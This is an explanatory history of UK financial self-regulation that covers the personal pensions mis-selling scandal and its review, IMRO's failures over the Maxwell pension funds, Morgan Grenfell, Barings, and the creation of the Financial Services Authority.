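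Personal pensions suited many people, especially the self-employed and employees whose employers had no scheme. Transfers were also harder to judge than opt-outs. A worker who had already left an employer would not lose any employer contributions by transferring, and some schemes did little to protect leavers' benefits from inflation. But for someone staying in a job with a good scheme, the right advice was nearly always to remain in the scheme.

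### Why the rules on advice did not stop it

The SROs' rules required an adviser to know the client, recommend something suitable and give best advice. An adviser who followed them could hardly have told a mid-career teacher to leave the teachers' scheme. Ryley and Virgo, two lawyers who worked on the mis-selling claims, list the usual breaches. Advisers did not ask about the employer's scheme, or did not explain that its benefits were guaranteed and that the employer contributed. They often did not mention that buyers who wanted a larger pension could pay extra into their existing scheme.

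Commission is the obvious explanation for the mis-selling. Kim Soin and Christian Huber, writing in an LSE magazine in 2013, considered it central to the problem because advisers earned money only when they sold something. An adviser who told a nurse to stay in her existing pension scheme earned no commission. Griggs describes salesmen who started selling after one day's training, and teachers who acted as agents for insurers and left leaflets in their colleagues' pigeonholes. When the government announced the closure of 31 coal mines in 1992, miners found pension salesmen's notices under their windscreen wipers.

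The rules were also vague on the crucial question of what counted as best advice. According to Slattery, FIMBRA regarded best advice as a grey area that it could not codify. LAUTRO did not tell its members until 1992 that a salesman should start by assuming that opting out of a final-salary scheme was not the best advice. FIMBRA and LAUTRO issued guidance on transfers that July, SIB followed in August, and IMRO in March 1993. By then most of the sales had taken place. LAUTRO could probably have issued its presumption in 1988, since it needed no new law and no advanced actuarial work.

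Part of the reason is that the regulators were as new as the product. They had to recruit staff, rewrite their rules whenever SIB changed its own, and deal with the commission dispute and FIMBRA's money problem. The firms also had staff to train, but Slattery finds that they focused more on winning a share of the new market.

Checking was weak too. The adviser's main record was the "fact find", a questionnaire about the client's circumstances, and many advisers filled it in badly or left parts blank. Even a complete questionnaire did not show an inspector whether the client was better off. SIB relied on the SROs' assessments of themselves. The PIA later required companies to report how many customers stopped paying into their policies, which was a better indicator of bad selling because it measured what happened after the sale.

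The division of territory made the problem harder to see. Besides LAUTRO and FIMBRA, IMRO regulated some pension consultants. The 1986 Act did not apply to employers' pension schemes as such, as Booth notes, so the bodies that regulated the sale did not oversee the scheme the customer was leaving. This division probably delayed the response, but it does not explain the bad advice, because the first systematic study found much the same standards in every regulator's territory.

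### The KPMG study

SIB's own analysis first showed widespread breaches among the firms it supervised directly. SIB then asked whether the SROs' members were any better. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, explained this sequence to the Commons (Hansard, 1994).

The study covered only transfers and drew on 735 client files from 61 firms. Hansard's *Private pensions* (1994) lists these firms as 43 members of FIMBRA, ten of LAUTRO and eight of IMRO. SRO officers examined the files and graded each on a four-category scale. The accountants KPMG Peat Marwick, whom SIB had hired in August 1993, summarised the results, and SIB published them on 16 December. The findings are more striking because the SROs had some reason to be lenient towards their own members.

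Only 9 per cent of the files were satisfactory, according to The Independent's *Nine in ten pension deals 'suspect'*. In 83 per cent, the seller had not collected enough information to meet the know-your-customer rule. The graders classed 37 per cent as suspect because they contained positive evidence of bad selling, such as a perverse recommendation or a misleading comparison with the old scheme. Before the 1992 guidance, LAUTRO's members had broken the rules in 95 per cent of transfers, and members of FIMBRA and IMRO in 89 per cent. Afterwards sellers handled about one transfer in five properly, so the guidance helped only a little.

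The study checked files without interviewing the clients or the advisers, and KPMG warned that a poor file did not prove poor advice. The industry stressed this limitation. Godfrey Jillings, FIMBRA's chief executive, told The Independent of his "gut feeling" that as few as 3 per cent of the 500,000 people who had transferred would need compensation. He complained that SIB had ignored his pleas to tone down the report. In the Lords debate of November 1994, Lord Jenkin, a former Conservative minister who chaired a mutual insurer, said that the public wrongly believed hundreds of thousands of people were due redress. His company had sold perhaps well over 100,000 pensions and had probably received fewer than 100 direct complaints.

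Jillings and Jenkin were right that 90 per cent bad files did not mean 90 per cent bad outcomes, but their estimates were far too low. Complaints were a poor guide because most buyers were years from retirement and did not know they had lost anything. SIB also underestimated the problem. *'Pensions abuse will cost millions'* (Durman, 1993) reported that SIB expected compensation to run to hundreds of millions of pounds but stay well short of £1 billion. That estimate covered transfers and did not yet include opt-outs and non-joiners.

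### A review in the hands of the sellers

SIB set up a steering group of regulators under its chief executive, and in October 1994 published the rules for an industry-wide review of past sales. Firms had to judge each sale by the standards in force at the time. A customer was due redress if the firm had materially broken the rules and the breach had caused a loss. The best remedy was to buy the customer back into the employer's scheme with the lost years restored. If this was impossible, or the firm thought the scheme's price unreasonable, the firm could add money to the personal pension instead. The PIA had to make its members carry out the review.

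Each firm reviewed its own sales, deciding whether its advice had broken the rules, whether the customer had lost money, and how much to offer. Ryley and Virgo regard this conflict of interest as the review's basic flaw. A firm could check first for either a breach of the rules or a loss, and if it found none, the case was over. Firms told customers it would be wise to take independent advice on an offer but almost never paid for it. The regulators checked only a sample of cases. A judge in one of the early lawsuits, *Cocking v Prudential*, called the arrangement a possible "source of unease".

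The PIA inspected Royal & SunAlliance, a large insurer, in 1997. According to i-law, a legal information service, the FSA believed that without this inspection the group might have missed up to 13,500 cases, 23 per cent of those it had to review, and failed to pay more than £32 million. A firm that had no such outside check might have left customers unpaid without anyone noticing.

Firms also had a financial reason to be slow. Someone who changed jobs, retired early or died while waiting could no longer rejoin the employer's scheme. The alternative, a lump sum added to the personal pension, was often cheaper for the firm. The size of the lump sum depended on assumptions about future investment growth that Ryley and Virgo considered optimistic. If growth fell short, the customer would bear the loss.

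The original aim was to finish most of the urgent cases by the end of 1995. These included people who had already retired or died, and older workers who had opted out but stayed with the same employer. A court challenge from the advisers' side to the legality of SIB's guidance held up the start, according to the economic secretary to the Treasury, Angela Knight, in Hansard (1995). Firms complained that employers' schemes were slow to supply information, but firms caused some of the delay themselves. SIB's chairman, Andrew Large, blamed their unduly elaborate questionnaires and issued guidelines that cut the questions from 200 to eight. Griggs reports that by the end of 1996 firms had fully reviewed just 5 per cent of about 400,000 urgent cases.

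Customers who had help did better. The Association of Teachers and Lecturers took up the case of Jennifer Brown, who had left the teachers' scheme on bad advice, and Abbey Life paid £20,933 to restore her pension. Another member of the union waited more than two years for £7,591 from a different insurer. Unions worried that the time limit for legal claims would expire before the review reached their members, and began to sue. By 1999 investors had issued more than 500 writs, though no case had gone to a full trial.

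After Labour took office in May 1997, Treasury ministers publicly named companies that had fallen behind and told the regulators to fine them heavily. The review then sped up, but its procedures were simplified at about the same time, and the FSA, as SIB was renamed that year, took charge of it. In 1998 the FSA extended the review to less urgent cases, mostly involving younger people, and The Independent reported that the total cost could reach £11 billion. Firms now had to write to customers and invite them to have their sales checked. The government also ran a new television campaign, and journalists pointed out that ministers had used television to sell the pensions ten years earlier.

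### The final numbers

Published totals differ because some count the cases firms reviewed and others count the people who had lost money. Hansard's *Personal pensions sales* (2002) reports how the review stood in October 2002, when it was nearly complete.

| Personal pensions review, October 2002 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,570,079 |
| Still to be reviewed | 41,028 |
| Financial loss found | 1,099,907 |
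| Loss already made good | 1,006,173 |
| Loss still to be made good | 93,734 |

Firms found a loss in 70 per cent of the cases they reviewed. This rate can't be applied to all personal pensions, because the review covered only people who could have had an employer's pension and, in the later stage, only those who answered the invitation. Firms also reviewed about 99,000 sales of separate top-up plans to people who could have topped up through their employer's scheme. Adding these gives the 1.7 million people whom Slattery and others cite.

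The Independent's *Cost of pension mis-selling reaches £11.8bn, says FSA* reports that redress came to £11.8 billion, including £300 million for the top-up plans. The remaining £11.5 billion averages roughly £10,500 for each personal pension case with a loss. Firms spent an estimated £2 billion more running the review.

The regulators fined 346 firms a total of £9.6 million during the review, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the redress. In 1996 IMRO fined four consultancies a total of £405,000, plus costs, for moving 14,000 employees out of company schemes, or about £29 an employee. The main penalty was redress, and people who had done nothing wrong often paid for it. Mutual insurers had no owners other than their policyholders, so the policyholders paid. Prudential had shareholders, but Slattery reports that it still charged 90 per cent of its bill to the fund it held for policyholders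 in general.

### Did the state cause the scandal?

Booth, who spent many years at the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, blames the change in the law. He argues in City AM's *Thatcher and the crisis* that Parliament led directly to the scandal when it stopped employers from requiring membership of their schemes, because sellers could then tempt people away from excellent pensions. He also regards the 1986 Act as the start of state control, so on this view the state created the danger and then supervised the bodies that failed to contain it.

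Lord Haskel reached a similar judgement from the left. He told the Lords that "the original mis-selling was by the Government themselves", because ministers had advertised the product and paid people to buy it. But he concluded that Britain needed direct state regulation, whereas Booth would rather have let employers set their own terms.

Their case has a good deal of truth. Employees could not have opted out of compulsory schemes without the change in the law, and the government launched personal pensions two months after the regulators started work. The cash incentives explain less, because ministers designed the bonus mainly to draw people out of SERPS, while the review compensated people who had given up an employer's pension. The advertisements, which presented employers' schemes as bondage, probably did more harm to that group.

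Even so, the law only allowed people to leave their employers' schemes, and whether they did depended on what they were told before they signed. The Fire Brigades Union warned its members from the beginning, and Griggs reports that only about 30 of roughly 40,000 opted for a private pension. By contrast, an estimated 27,000 teachers had bought one by 1993. Jenkin was also a trustee of an employer's scheme whose managers made a point of telling would-be leavers what they would give up, and very few left. Firefighters had an unusually generous scheme and a determined union, so their experience may not apply to every workforce. But employees in both schemes were under the same law and saw the same advertisements as everyone else, and a plain warning was enough to keep nearly all of them from leaving.

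Better policing of sales would therefore have prevented many of the losses, most easily those from opt-outs and non-joining. A regulator could question a sale to someone who was staying in a job with a final-salary scheme without forecasting investment returns. Transfers required more judgement, and the weak effect of the 1992 guidance suggests that rules would have achieved little without inspectors and penalties.

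It is less clear that a state regulator would have done that policing. The firms that SIB supervised directly, rather than through a members' organisation, handled transfers as badly as the rest. Unsuitable transfers were also common later under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the statutory regulator that succeeded the FSA. In 2017, 7,834 members of the British Steel pension scheme moved £2.8 billion into other pensions. Independent advisers informed 95 per cent of those decisions, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel pension scheme* (2022). The FCA itself concluded that 46 per cent of the transfers were unsuitable, according to the Complaints Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report*.

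The British Steel case was far smaller, but it makes it hard to blame the earlier losses on industry control alone. In both periods, the law let people give up a guaranteed pension, and advisers stood to gain when they did. The SROs can still be blamed for acting slowly, because they took four years to give their members a warning that critics had given ministers before the first personal pension went on sale.

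## IMRO and the Maxwell pension funds

IMRO regulated Britain's fund managers. Its worst failure involved two firms that managed pension money for companies controlled by the publisher Robert Maxwell, who owned the *Daily Mirror*. IMRO admitted both firms in 1988 and was responsible for inspecting them. Maxwell disappeared from his yacht on 5 November 1991, and within weeks it emerged that much of his employees' pension money was missing.

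*Unravelling the web* (Newell, 2021) puts the missing sum at some £450 million and the number of scheme members affected at more than 32,000. Newell later chaired a trust that helped them. Other estimates of the sum range from £400 million to £500 million because the companies' records were in chaos. In June 1992 a minister told the Lords that about 35,000 people had claims on the funds, just over 15,000 of them already pensioners or pensioners' dependants (Hansard, 1992).

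### How the money left the funds

Maxwell's group had some 400 companies, many of which he had bought together with their healthy pension schemes. He therefore controlled the pensions of people who had never chosen to work for him, including some who had already retired. Most of the schemes' assets went into one pool, the Common Investment Fund, in which each scheme held units. Pooling is a cheap and sensible way to invest, but nobody had valued this pool in the 18 months before the group collapsed, so it was hard to tell which scheme owned what.

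Bishopsgate Investment Management (BIM) ran the pool. It had no staff of its own and relied on employees of another Maxwell company. When BIM applied to join IMRO, it belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein. In 1989 the Maxwell Charitable Trust bought it for £1. Maxwell effectively controlled that trust, and the pension funds appointed none of its trustees. London & Bishopsgate International Investment Management (LBI), which was 75 per cent owned by Maxwell's side, also managed pension money.

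Maxwell had treated the funds as a source of cash for years. IPE, a pensions magazine, traces loans from the Mirror pension fund to his private businesses back to 1985. In February 1986 the fund paid £17.1 million for a building next to the Mirror's offices and leased it to another of his companies, according to the finance magazine The CFO. The funds also bought shares in Maxwell Communication Corporation (MCC), his main public company. The government did not limit such "self-investment" to 5 per cent of a fund until after the scandal.

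The largest losses came from using the funds' shares as security for bank loans. In outline, it worked like this:

1. A pension scheme owned shares in outside companies, and BIM looked after the certificates.
2. BIM passed the shares to one of Maxwell's private companies, sometimes as "stock lending". In ordinary stock lending, the borrower pays a fee, puts up security of similar value and later returns the shares.
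3. The private company deposited the certificates with a bank and borrowed against them.
4. The loans kept failing companies going and supported the price of MCC and Mirror Group shares, which then served as security for more loans.
5. When the companies could not repay, the banks kept the shares, and the scheme had only a claim on an insolvent business.

Newell describes another company, Bishopsgate Investment Trust, that seemed to exist only to move certificates from BIM to the private companies. The Maxwell firms had similar names and the same directors, who could sign for both sides of a transfer. In The Independent's *Fund manager queried deals*, a former BIM manager describes learning that 22 million shares in the Israeli company Teva, owned by the pension funds, had been used as collateral for a bank's lending. He was giving evidence at the trial of Maxwell's sons, Kevin and Ian, and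 their associate Larry Trachtenberg. The jury acquitted all three in January 1996.

### What IMRO knew when it admitted the firms

Government inspectors had concluded in 1971 that Maxwell was "not in our opinion a person who can be relied on" to run a public company. The Financial Services Act allowed IMRO to admit only "fit and proper" firms, so it could have given that finding considerable weight. But the old law gave the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) few grounds for refusing a licence. The DTI licensed LBI on 26 April 1988, three days before the new system took over.

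Trachtenberg, an LBI director, wrote in a memorandum to Kevin Maxwell that this licence should strengthen the firm's application to IMRO. Labour's Michael Meacher quoted the memorandum in the Commons as proof that the DTI had let Maxwell in (Hansard, 1992). A month later, the Treasury minister Anthony Nelson replied that IMRO had followed all its normal procedures and had not relied on the licence (Hansard, 1992).

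Nelson's answer cleared the DTI but implicated IMRO. IMRO admitted the two firms in June and July 1988, when, according to the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Wigoder, it knew that Robert Maxwell was chairman of both. IMRO later maintained that it had been right to admit them and that its checks were thorough. The House of Commons Social Security Committee thought that IMRO did not really understand what it was approving. The committee's view is more convincing, at least for BIM. IMRO was checking the wrong things if it could complete every check and still approve a pension manager with no staff and an owner in Liechtenstein.

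### What the inspections missed

Wigoder told the Lords that a representative of the Mirror pensioners wrote to IMRO in October 1988, warning that investing pension money in MCC put the funds at risk and asking for an inquiry. IMRO raised this with Maxwell's side, received a 75-page letter from his lawyers and took the matter no further. It did not visit again until September 1990, when it reported that everything seemed to be in order and that it knew nothing adverse about Maxwell. According to Meacher, IMRO gave LBI a clean bill of health even though it had found "no formal record" of certain transactions and considered such a record an essential control.

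IMRO's own review supports the criticism from Wigoder and Meacher, who had reason to make its conduct sound bad because both were pressing the government to pay the pensioners. The Independent's *Imro* (1992) prints extracts in which IMRO admits that it applied its monitoring "over-literally as regards returns and visits". Returns were forms that firms filled in about themselves. Staff followed procedures conscientiously but mostly "without flair and imagination", each team planned its own visits, and senior managers did too little checking. IMRO did not always monitor members more closely after identifying them as high-risk.

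This kind of inspection was badly suited to detecting the Maxwell fraud. A scheme could still own shares on paper after a bank had taken the certificates as security, so an inspector who read only BIM's records might find nothing wrong. To discover the loss, he would have had to check with someone outside BIM, for instance by asking whoever held the certificates to confirm that they held them for the pension fund. The Mirror pensioners had given IMRO a warning from outside the firm, but IMRO accepted the answer it got from the firm's lawyers.

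IMRO's immunity from damages made it safer to challenge rich opponents such as Maxwell, who was notorious for using writs to silence newspapers. However, the immunity gave IMRO no reason to suspect him.

### The official findings

SIB published a summary of IMRO's review on 9 July 1992, with its own harsher assessment. It withheld the full text because publication might have prejudiced criminal trials. IMRO judged its own performance "not good enough". SIB added that IMRO had been "unduly ready to rely on the good faith and professionalism" of the people it dealt with. SIB wanted IMRO to pay attention to press reports and market talk, treat firms' assurances more sceptically, and tighten its rules on board members' private interests.

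SIB also considered withdrawing IMRO's recognition, a step it had never considered for any SRO before, according to Nisse and Durman (1992), in *Lamont takes regulators to task*. SIB's board decided unanimously to keep and strengthen IMRO. IMRO's chairman had already resigned, and SIB pressed the chief executive, John Morgan, to leave before his planned retirement. Withdrawal would have left SIB to find another regulator for well over a thousand firms, so the threat was hard to use, as was the minister's power to take back SIB's own authority.

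SIB was also partly to blame. *Doubts about Imro recalled* (Durman, 1993) reports a review in which SIB's new chairman, Andrew Large, admitted that it had worried about the quality of IMRO's monitoring since 1988. However, SIB had not recognised how poor the monitoring was.

The Social Security Committee had reported in March 1992, four months before SIB, although Kevin and Ian Maxwell had refused to answer its questions. In Newell's paraphrase, it found that BIM was entirely under Robert Maxwell's control and was never suited to managing pension money independently. The committee strongly criticised IMRO and called for a thorough review of pension law, which the government set up that June under the lawyer Roy Goode.

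The DTI's inspectors took almost nine years to report, partly because they had to wait for the criminal trial. Their 2001 report was over 700 pages long and cost £10 million. It dealt mainly with Mirror Group Newspapers and its sale of shares to the public in April 1991, so it is a better guide to the auditors and advisers than to IMRO. The inspectors put most of the blame on Robert and Kevin Maxwell, according to PrintWeek's *Maxwell report too lengthy and costly*.

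### Which failures came from self-regulation

IMRO's defenders said that people closer to Maxwell had seen more and done nothing, and there is a lot of evidence for this.

Under trust law, trustees had to protect the schemes' money, but the Maxwell family dominated the companies that acted as trustees. IMRO regulated fund managers and was not responsible for making trustees do their duty. IMRO and SIB had complained to the DTI for years that the overlap between trust law and the 1986 Act was unclear, but SIB concluded that this uncertainty made no material difference to how IMRO regulated the Maxwell firms. Hansard's *Maxwell companies pension funds* (1991) records that IMRO had made no representations to the DTI about Maxwell's pension funds before he died.

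**Auditing.** Coopers & Lybrand Deloitte audited both the companies and their pension funds. The accounts for the year to April 1990 did not arrive until well over a year later. The DTI inspectors found the firm knew about the practices in the pension funds, according to Accountancy Age's *£10m Maxwell report slams auditors* (2001). PwC, the firm's successor, accepted the criticism but said Coopers had been deliberately deceived.

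Banks accepted shares that belonged to the pension funds as security for loans to Maxwell's private companies. Baroness Hollis, a Labour peer, asked whether any of the banks had seen accounts for the whole group. Meacher said in June 1992 that the banks still held £200 million in stolen assets.

In March 1991 the Department of Trade and Industry received its inspectors' report on Bestwood, a smaller group that had suffered a similar theft of pension money. The Independent reported that the department took more than a year to pass on the recommendations, and that most of the Maxwell money left the funds about four months after the report arrived.

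The Governor of the Bank of England concluded from this long list that the case "does not of itself make a good object lesson" about self-regulation. In his April 1992 speech, published in the Bank of England's *Man bites watchdog*, he argued that banks, shareholders and regulators had each relied too much on somebody else. He was right that IMRO was one weak point among many. Even an efficient IMRO would have faced captive trustees and might have discovered the fraud too late to save most of the money.

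But the Governor spoke three months before IMRO and SIB published their findings, which concern the qualities that were supposed to justify self-regulation. Ministers had chosen practitioners because they would know the market and spot wrongdoers. IMRO ignored market talk and trusted Maxwell, whom government inspectors had publicly condemned. Labour's Paul Boateng told the Commons that if closeness to the market did not make a regulator sceptical, the basis of the system was in doubt. There is little direct evidence that IMRO favoured Maxwell because he was prominent or because his firms paid fees. Its clearest failings were that it readily assumed good faith and depended on what firms told it. A state inspectorate can have both faults, but it could not have defended them as benefits of being close to the industry.

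Self-regulation also left the victims with nobody to hold to account. Warner (1992), in *City*, accepted that a government regulator might have done no better, but argued that the government would then have been liable for the loss. The collapse of the investment firm Barlow Clowes in 1988 supported his argument. The ombudsman for complaints against government departments criticised the DTI, which had licensed the firm, and the government paid investors more than £150 million. The same ombudsman had no power to investigate IMRO.

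The Maxwell schemes received only £2.5 million in emergency government money, which they had to repay if they recovered enough assets. One retired man with a pension of £10,000 a year had been told to expect a guaranteed minimum of £201.68. Ministers asked the City for donations, and Newell's trust raised just under £6 million. Many firms that had dealt with Maxwell feared that donating would look like admitting guilt, and those that had avoided him thought others should pay. Most members' pensions were safe only after Sir John Cuckney, the trust's first chairman, brokered a £276 million settlement in March 1995. Parliament then created a statutory pensions regulator and a compensation scheme funded by a levy on employers' schemes.

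### Morgan Grenfell: had IMRO learned?

After 1992 IMRO began rating its members by risk and put about 150 of them under "enhanced monitoring", with more frequent visits. Its next big test was Deutsche Bank's Morgan Grenfell Asset Management, where Peter Young, a star manager, ran three European funds for small investors. The rules limited unlisted shares, which are hard to value and sell, to 10 per cent of a fund. Young's funds held 33 per cent, according to The Herald's *Former Grenfell staff suspended*, and he hid some of the holdings behind companies in Luxembourg. The firm suspended dealings in the funds for three days in September 1996, and Deutsche Bank bought £180 million of their securities to stabilise them.

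| | Maxwell | Morgan Grenfell |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal broke | November 1991 | September 1996 |
| People affected | 32,000 to 35,000 scheme members | About 170,000 investors |
| Scale | About £450 million missing | About £400 million total cost to Deutsche Bank |
| Main settlement | £276 million, after more than three years | About £200 million, agreed in four months |
| Largest fine | £750,000, on the fund manager Invesco | £2 million, plus more than £1 million in costs |

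IMRO was much quicker and tougher this time. *Morgan pays pounds 200m in compensation* (Cicutti, 1997) describes the formula it agreed with the firm, under which investors got back their losses with 6 per cent interest. The losses were calculated by comparing Young's funds with similar ones. His main fund had grown by 2.05 per cent, while its rivals averaged 15.4 per cent. The first payments went out in April 1997, less than eight months after the suspension. *Morgan Grenfell fined record pounds 2m over Young* (Stevenson, 1997) reports that the £2 million fine that month was almost three times the previous record. IMRO also fined the two companies that had been the funds' trustees, and suspended four former directors for between 16 months and three years.

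IMRO even punished Morgan Grenfell over a manager who, it said, had kept to the letter of the rules but not their spirit. This was a clear change from its over-literal monitoring of Maxwell. But the fine was only about 0.5 per cent of what the affair cost Deutsche Bank, so compensation was again a far heavier penalty.

The speed of the compensation is weaker evidence about IMRO, because Deutsche Bank could afford to pay and wanted to save the firm's reputation, whereas Maxwell's companies were bankrupt. The Herald's *Getting wise after the event* observed that a similar loss could have brought down a smaller, independent fund manager.

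Detection shows less sign of improvement. Morgan Grenfell dated Young's irregular trading from August 1995, so it continued for about thirteen months before the suspension. IMRO found that at least one director had known of serious problems for the last five of those months. Keith Percy, the firm's former chief executive, later accepted a reprimand. One of the lessons he lists in The CFO's *Lessons in fraud detection* is that a chief executive cannot rely solely on advice from his own compliance department. An outside regulator has even less reason to do so. Four years after the Maxwell review, IMRO's closer monitoring had not stopped a manager from hiding investments for more than a year.

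## Why the British bodies were abolished

IMRO fined Morgan Grenfell in April 1997. On 20 May the new Labour government announced that it would replace IMRO and the other SROs with a single statutory regulator. The Conservatives had considered a similar step four years earlier and decided against it.

### The Large report

The Chancellor, Norman Lamont, ordered a review in July 1992, after the Maxwell affair had exposed weaknesses in both IMRO and SIB. He gave the job to Andrew Large, SIB's new chairman, so SIB was in effect reviewing itself. Large's report, *Financial services regulation: making the two tier system work* (1993), kept to the aim in its subtitle. Large considered a fully statutory regulator but did not think anyone had yet made the case for one. Lamont agreed, saying that firms and investors would not welcome another upheaval and that its benefits were "far from guaranteed"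 (Hansard, 1993).

Large wanted SIB to spend less time writing rules and more time supervising the SROs. It would agree objectives with each SRO, hold formal reviews, visit them and make sure they enforced their rules. It would also study what regulation cost firms and publish a progress report every six months. Firms that SIB regulated directly would be encouraged to move to an SRO, which would help the planned PIA.

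The Independent's *View from City Road* column (1993) found it surprising that SIB was not already supervising the SROs in this way. It also criticised Large for not asking for the power to assign firms to a particular SRO, which would have spared the PIA much of its trouble recruiting them. Large was "reasonably confident" that two tiers would cost less than one central regulator. The column replied that nobody could test this, and that a single body might react faster to early warnings.

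Some of Large's programme worked. SIB forced through the PIA in 1994, which cut the number of SROs from four to three, and IMRO hired more people to monitor its members. But SIB still had no good way to correct an SRO short of withdrawing its recognition. Large had said he would ask for new legislation if his powers proved too weak. By July 1995, five months after Barings collapsed, he was calling for "a new business plan for financial regulation", as the Labour peer Lord Eatwell reminded the Lords that month (Hansard, 1995).

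### Barings and divided responsibility

Barings was a London merchant bank more than 230 years old. From 1992 Nick Leeson ran a trading business for its subsidiary in Singapore. He was authorised to make low-risk trades that profited from small price differences between nearly identical Japanese share futures in Singapore and Osaka. Instead he bet on where the market would go. He also secretly sold options, which would make money if Japanese share prices stayed steady and lose it if they moved sharply. After an earthquake hit Kobe in January 1995, his losses soared and he increased his bets.

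Leeson's hidden losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. They had reached £827 million when Barings failed on 26 February 1995, according to Chancellor Kenneth Clarke's statement in Hansard (1995). Closing out his positions raised the total to £927 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The group's recorded capital was about £350 million. Its draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after deducting a bonus pool of the same size.

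Leeson could hide the losses because he also ran the office that processed the paperwork for his own trades. Barings' internal auditors recommended ending this arrangement in 1994, but managers left it in place. By the end, Barings' London office had sent £742 million to Singapore, and no manager had asked why a supposedly riskless business needed so much cash.

Responsibility for supervising Barings was split. The Bank of England supervised the group as a whole. The Securities and Futures Authority (SFA), the SRO for securities firms, knew the securities business better, but according to *Barings report avoids central issue* (Eisenhammer, 1995), it looked only at parts of what Barings did in Britain. The Singapore exchange oversaw its own market.

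The Bank of England made the most serious regulatory mistakes. Banks normally had to notify it before taking on an exposure worth more than 25 per cent of their capital. In 1993 it informally excused Barings from this rule, and it took almost two years to reimpose the limit. Dubow (2020), one of the Bank's own supervisors, writes in *2020 hindsight* that no securities trading business had received such a waiver before, and that no committee of senior managers examined it. The Bank also agreed to supervise Barings' bank and its main securities company as if they were one, which loosened control over the money going to Singapore.

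According to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*, Singapore's own inquiry thought the Singapore exchange, too, could have spotted signs of irregularities, though it accepted that the exchange was not responsible for managing its members' affairs.

The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (July 1995) set out the official British findings. As Clarke summarised them, Leeson had deceived his employers, and Barings' controls had failed badly enough to let him. The Bank of England had been entitled to rely on foreign regulators and on what Barings told it, but it had made errors of judgement. The inquiry could not establish whether the delay over the 25 per cent limit had contributed to the collapse. It made 17 recommendations to the Bank and saw no need for fundamental change to the regulatory framework.

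*'The Old Lady and the Alchemist' or 'The Collapse of Barings'* objects that the Bank's own Governor chaired the board that reached these conclusions. Clarke had partly anticipated this objection by asking the board's independent members to review the regulators separately, with lawyers and accountants from outside the Bank.

The collapse of Barings is weak evidence against self-regulation. The bank's main supervisor was a public body with statutory powers, and it trusted the bank's managers much as IMRO had trusted Maxwell. The SFA played a minor part. It received inaccurate reports from Barings, and the inquiry drew some lessons for it, but it did not supervise the trading in Singapore. The SFA attracted more anger afterwards, when it cleared Barings' chairman and his deputy of responsibility. A spokesman for investors who had lost money told The Independent that this "beggars belief".

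The case against divided responsibility is stronger. The regulator that understood securities was not supervising the group, and the inquiry recommended that the Bank learn more about its banks' other businesses and work more closely with other regulators. But the Bank granted the 1993 concession alone, to a bank it supervised. A merged British regulator would still have depended on Singapore for information about events there, and on managers who did not know what their own trader was doing.

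Gordon Brown, then Labour's Treasury spokesman, blamed "a flawed structure of regulation" and asked whether a new banking commission should take over from the Bank. Clarke called it facile to "move a lot of brass plates about" and leave the same people doing the regulating.

### From Labour's plan to the Financial Services Authority

Labour had wanted a statutory commission since 1986. *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a 2000 article by Michael Taylor, explains that in opposition the party planned to make SIB a proper statutory body that would absorb the SROs. Taylor, who had worked at the Bank of England, had his own proposal for reform, known as Twin Peaks, with one regulator for the soundness of firms and another for consumer protection. The first part of his article points out that Labour's policy handbook was much vaguer and promised only to strengthen and simplify the system.

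Labour won the election on 1 May 1997. On 6 May Brown, now Chancellor, gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. On 20 May he told the Commons that the Bank would lose banking supervision to an enlarged SIB, which would also take over the work of the SROs. Hansard (1997) records his reasons:

- The two-tier system was inefficient, confused investors and did not make clear who was responsible for what.
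- Banks, securities firms and insurers increasingly did each other's business, so one group could have many supervisors. A bank might report to five.
- The system was not protecting investors well enough. Of 600,000 people who had been mis-sold personal pensions, Brown said, only 7,000 had received compensation.

He promised a "fully statutory system, which will put the public interest first", but also said he wanted to keep practitioners involved. Clarke, now in opposition, accused him of making "policy on the hoof" and throwing regulation into turmoil without detailed proposals.

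Clarke had a point about the speed. *Secret agenda for 'SuperSIB'* (Halstead, 1997) reported within days that the government had already settled several questions on which it was about to consult. The three SROs would in practice become one body before Parliament changed the law. SIB delivered a plan that July. Taylor said in Accountancy Age's *Judgement day* (1997) that the plan's writers had been given no time and seemed to have taken an ordinary SRO and "fed it on steroids".

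SIB was using its new name, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), by November 1997. The Bank of England Act 1998 moved banking supervision to the FSA, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave it the rest of its powers. When the 2000 Act came fully into force at the end of 30 November 2001, the FSA became the single regulator and the SROs lost their remaining legal powers.

### Public trust after the scandals

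The simplest explanation for the system's end is that scandals destroyed public trust in it. Taylor thinks none had more effect than the mis-selling of pensions, which damaged confidence in both the product and its regulators. Labour blamed self-regulation for the affair, and most victims were still waiting for redress when Brown spoke.

However, the system survived its scandals for years. After the Maxwell thefts came to light in 1991, the government kept both tiers. Ministers still did not propose abolition after SIB published its damning study of pension transfers in December 1993. Later scandals did not always bring structural change either. Kim Soin and Christian Huber's LSE article gives the example of the mis-selling of mortgage endowments, savings policies meant to pay off a home loan. Complaints peaked at 70,000 a year in the early 2000s, but no powerful group treated them as proof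 that the regulatory system was at fault.

Soin and Huber conclude that scandals "do not speak for themselves". Rival camps use them to argue for the regulation they already prefer. This fits Labour, which wanted a statutory commission before anyone had bought a personal pension. Their chronology is less convincing. They say the pensions scandal ended the dominance of practitioners, but they date that end to 1988, when sales of personal pensions had only just begun.

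Regulators' failures also drew more attention than their successes. *Making a Modern Central Bank* (2020) observes that people noticed the Bank of England's failures but not its fairly successful handling of a crisis among small banks in the early 1990s. A regulator gets little credit for preventing a collapse, so public anger is a poor measure of how well it works overall.

### Too many regulators

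The overlap between regulators was central to Brown's case, and it was a real problem. The SROs had divided up the investment business in the 1980s, when banks, insurers and securities firms were easier to tell apart. By the mid-1990s the big banks owned securities firms and had links with insurers. Each regulator oversaw only part of such a group, and Taylor argues that none could easily judge the risks of the whole.

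The British government later listed the nine bodies that the FSA replaced, in the G20's *UK Case Study*. They were:

- the three remaining SROs, namely the PIA, the SFA and IMRO;
- SIB;
- the banking supervisors at the Bank of England;
- the insurance supervisors at the Treasury;
- the Building Societies Commission;
- the Friendly Societies Commission and the Registry of Friendly Societies, which dealt with small mutual bodies and credit unions.

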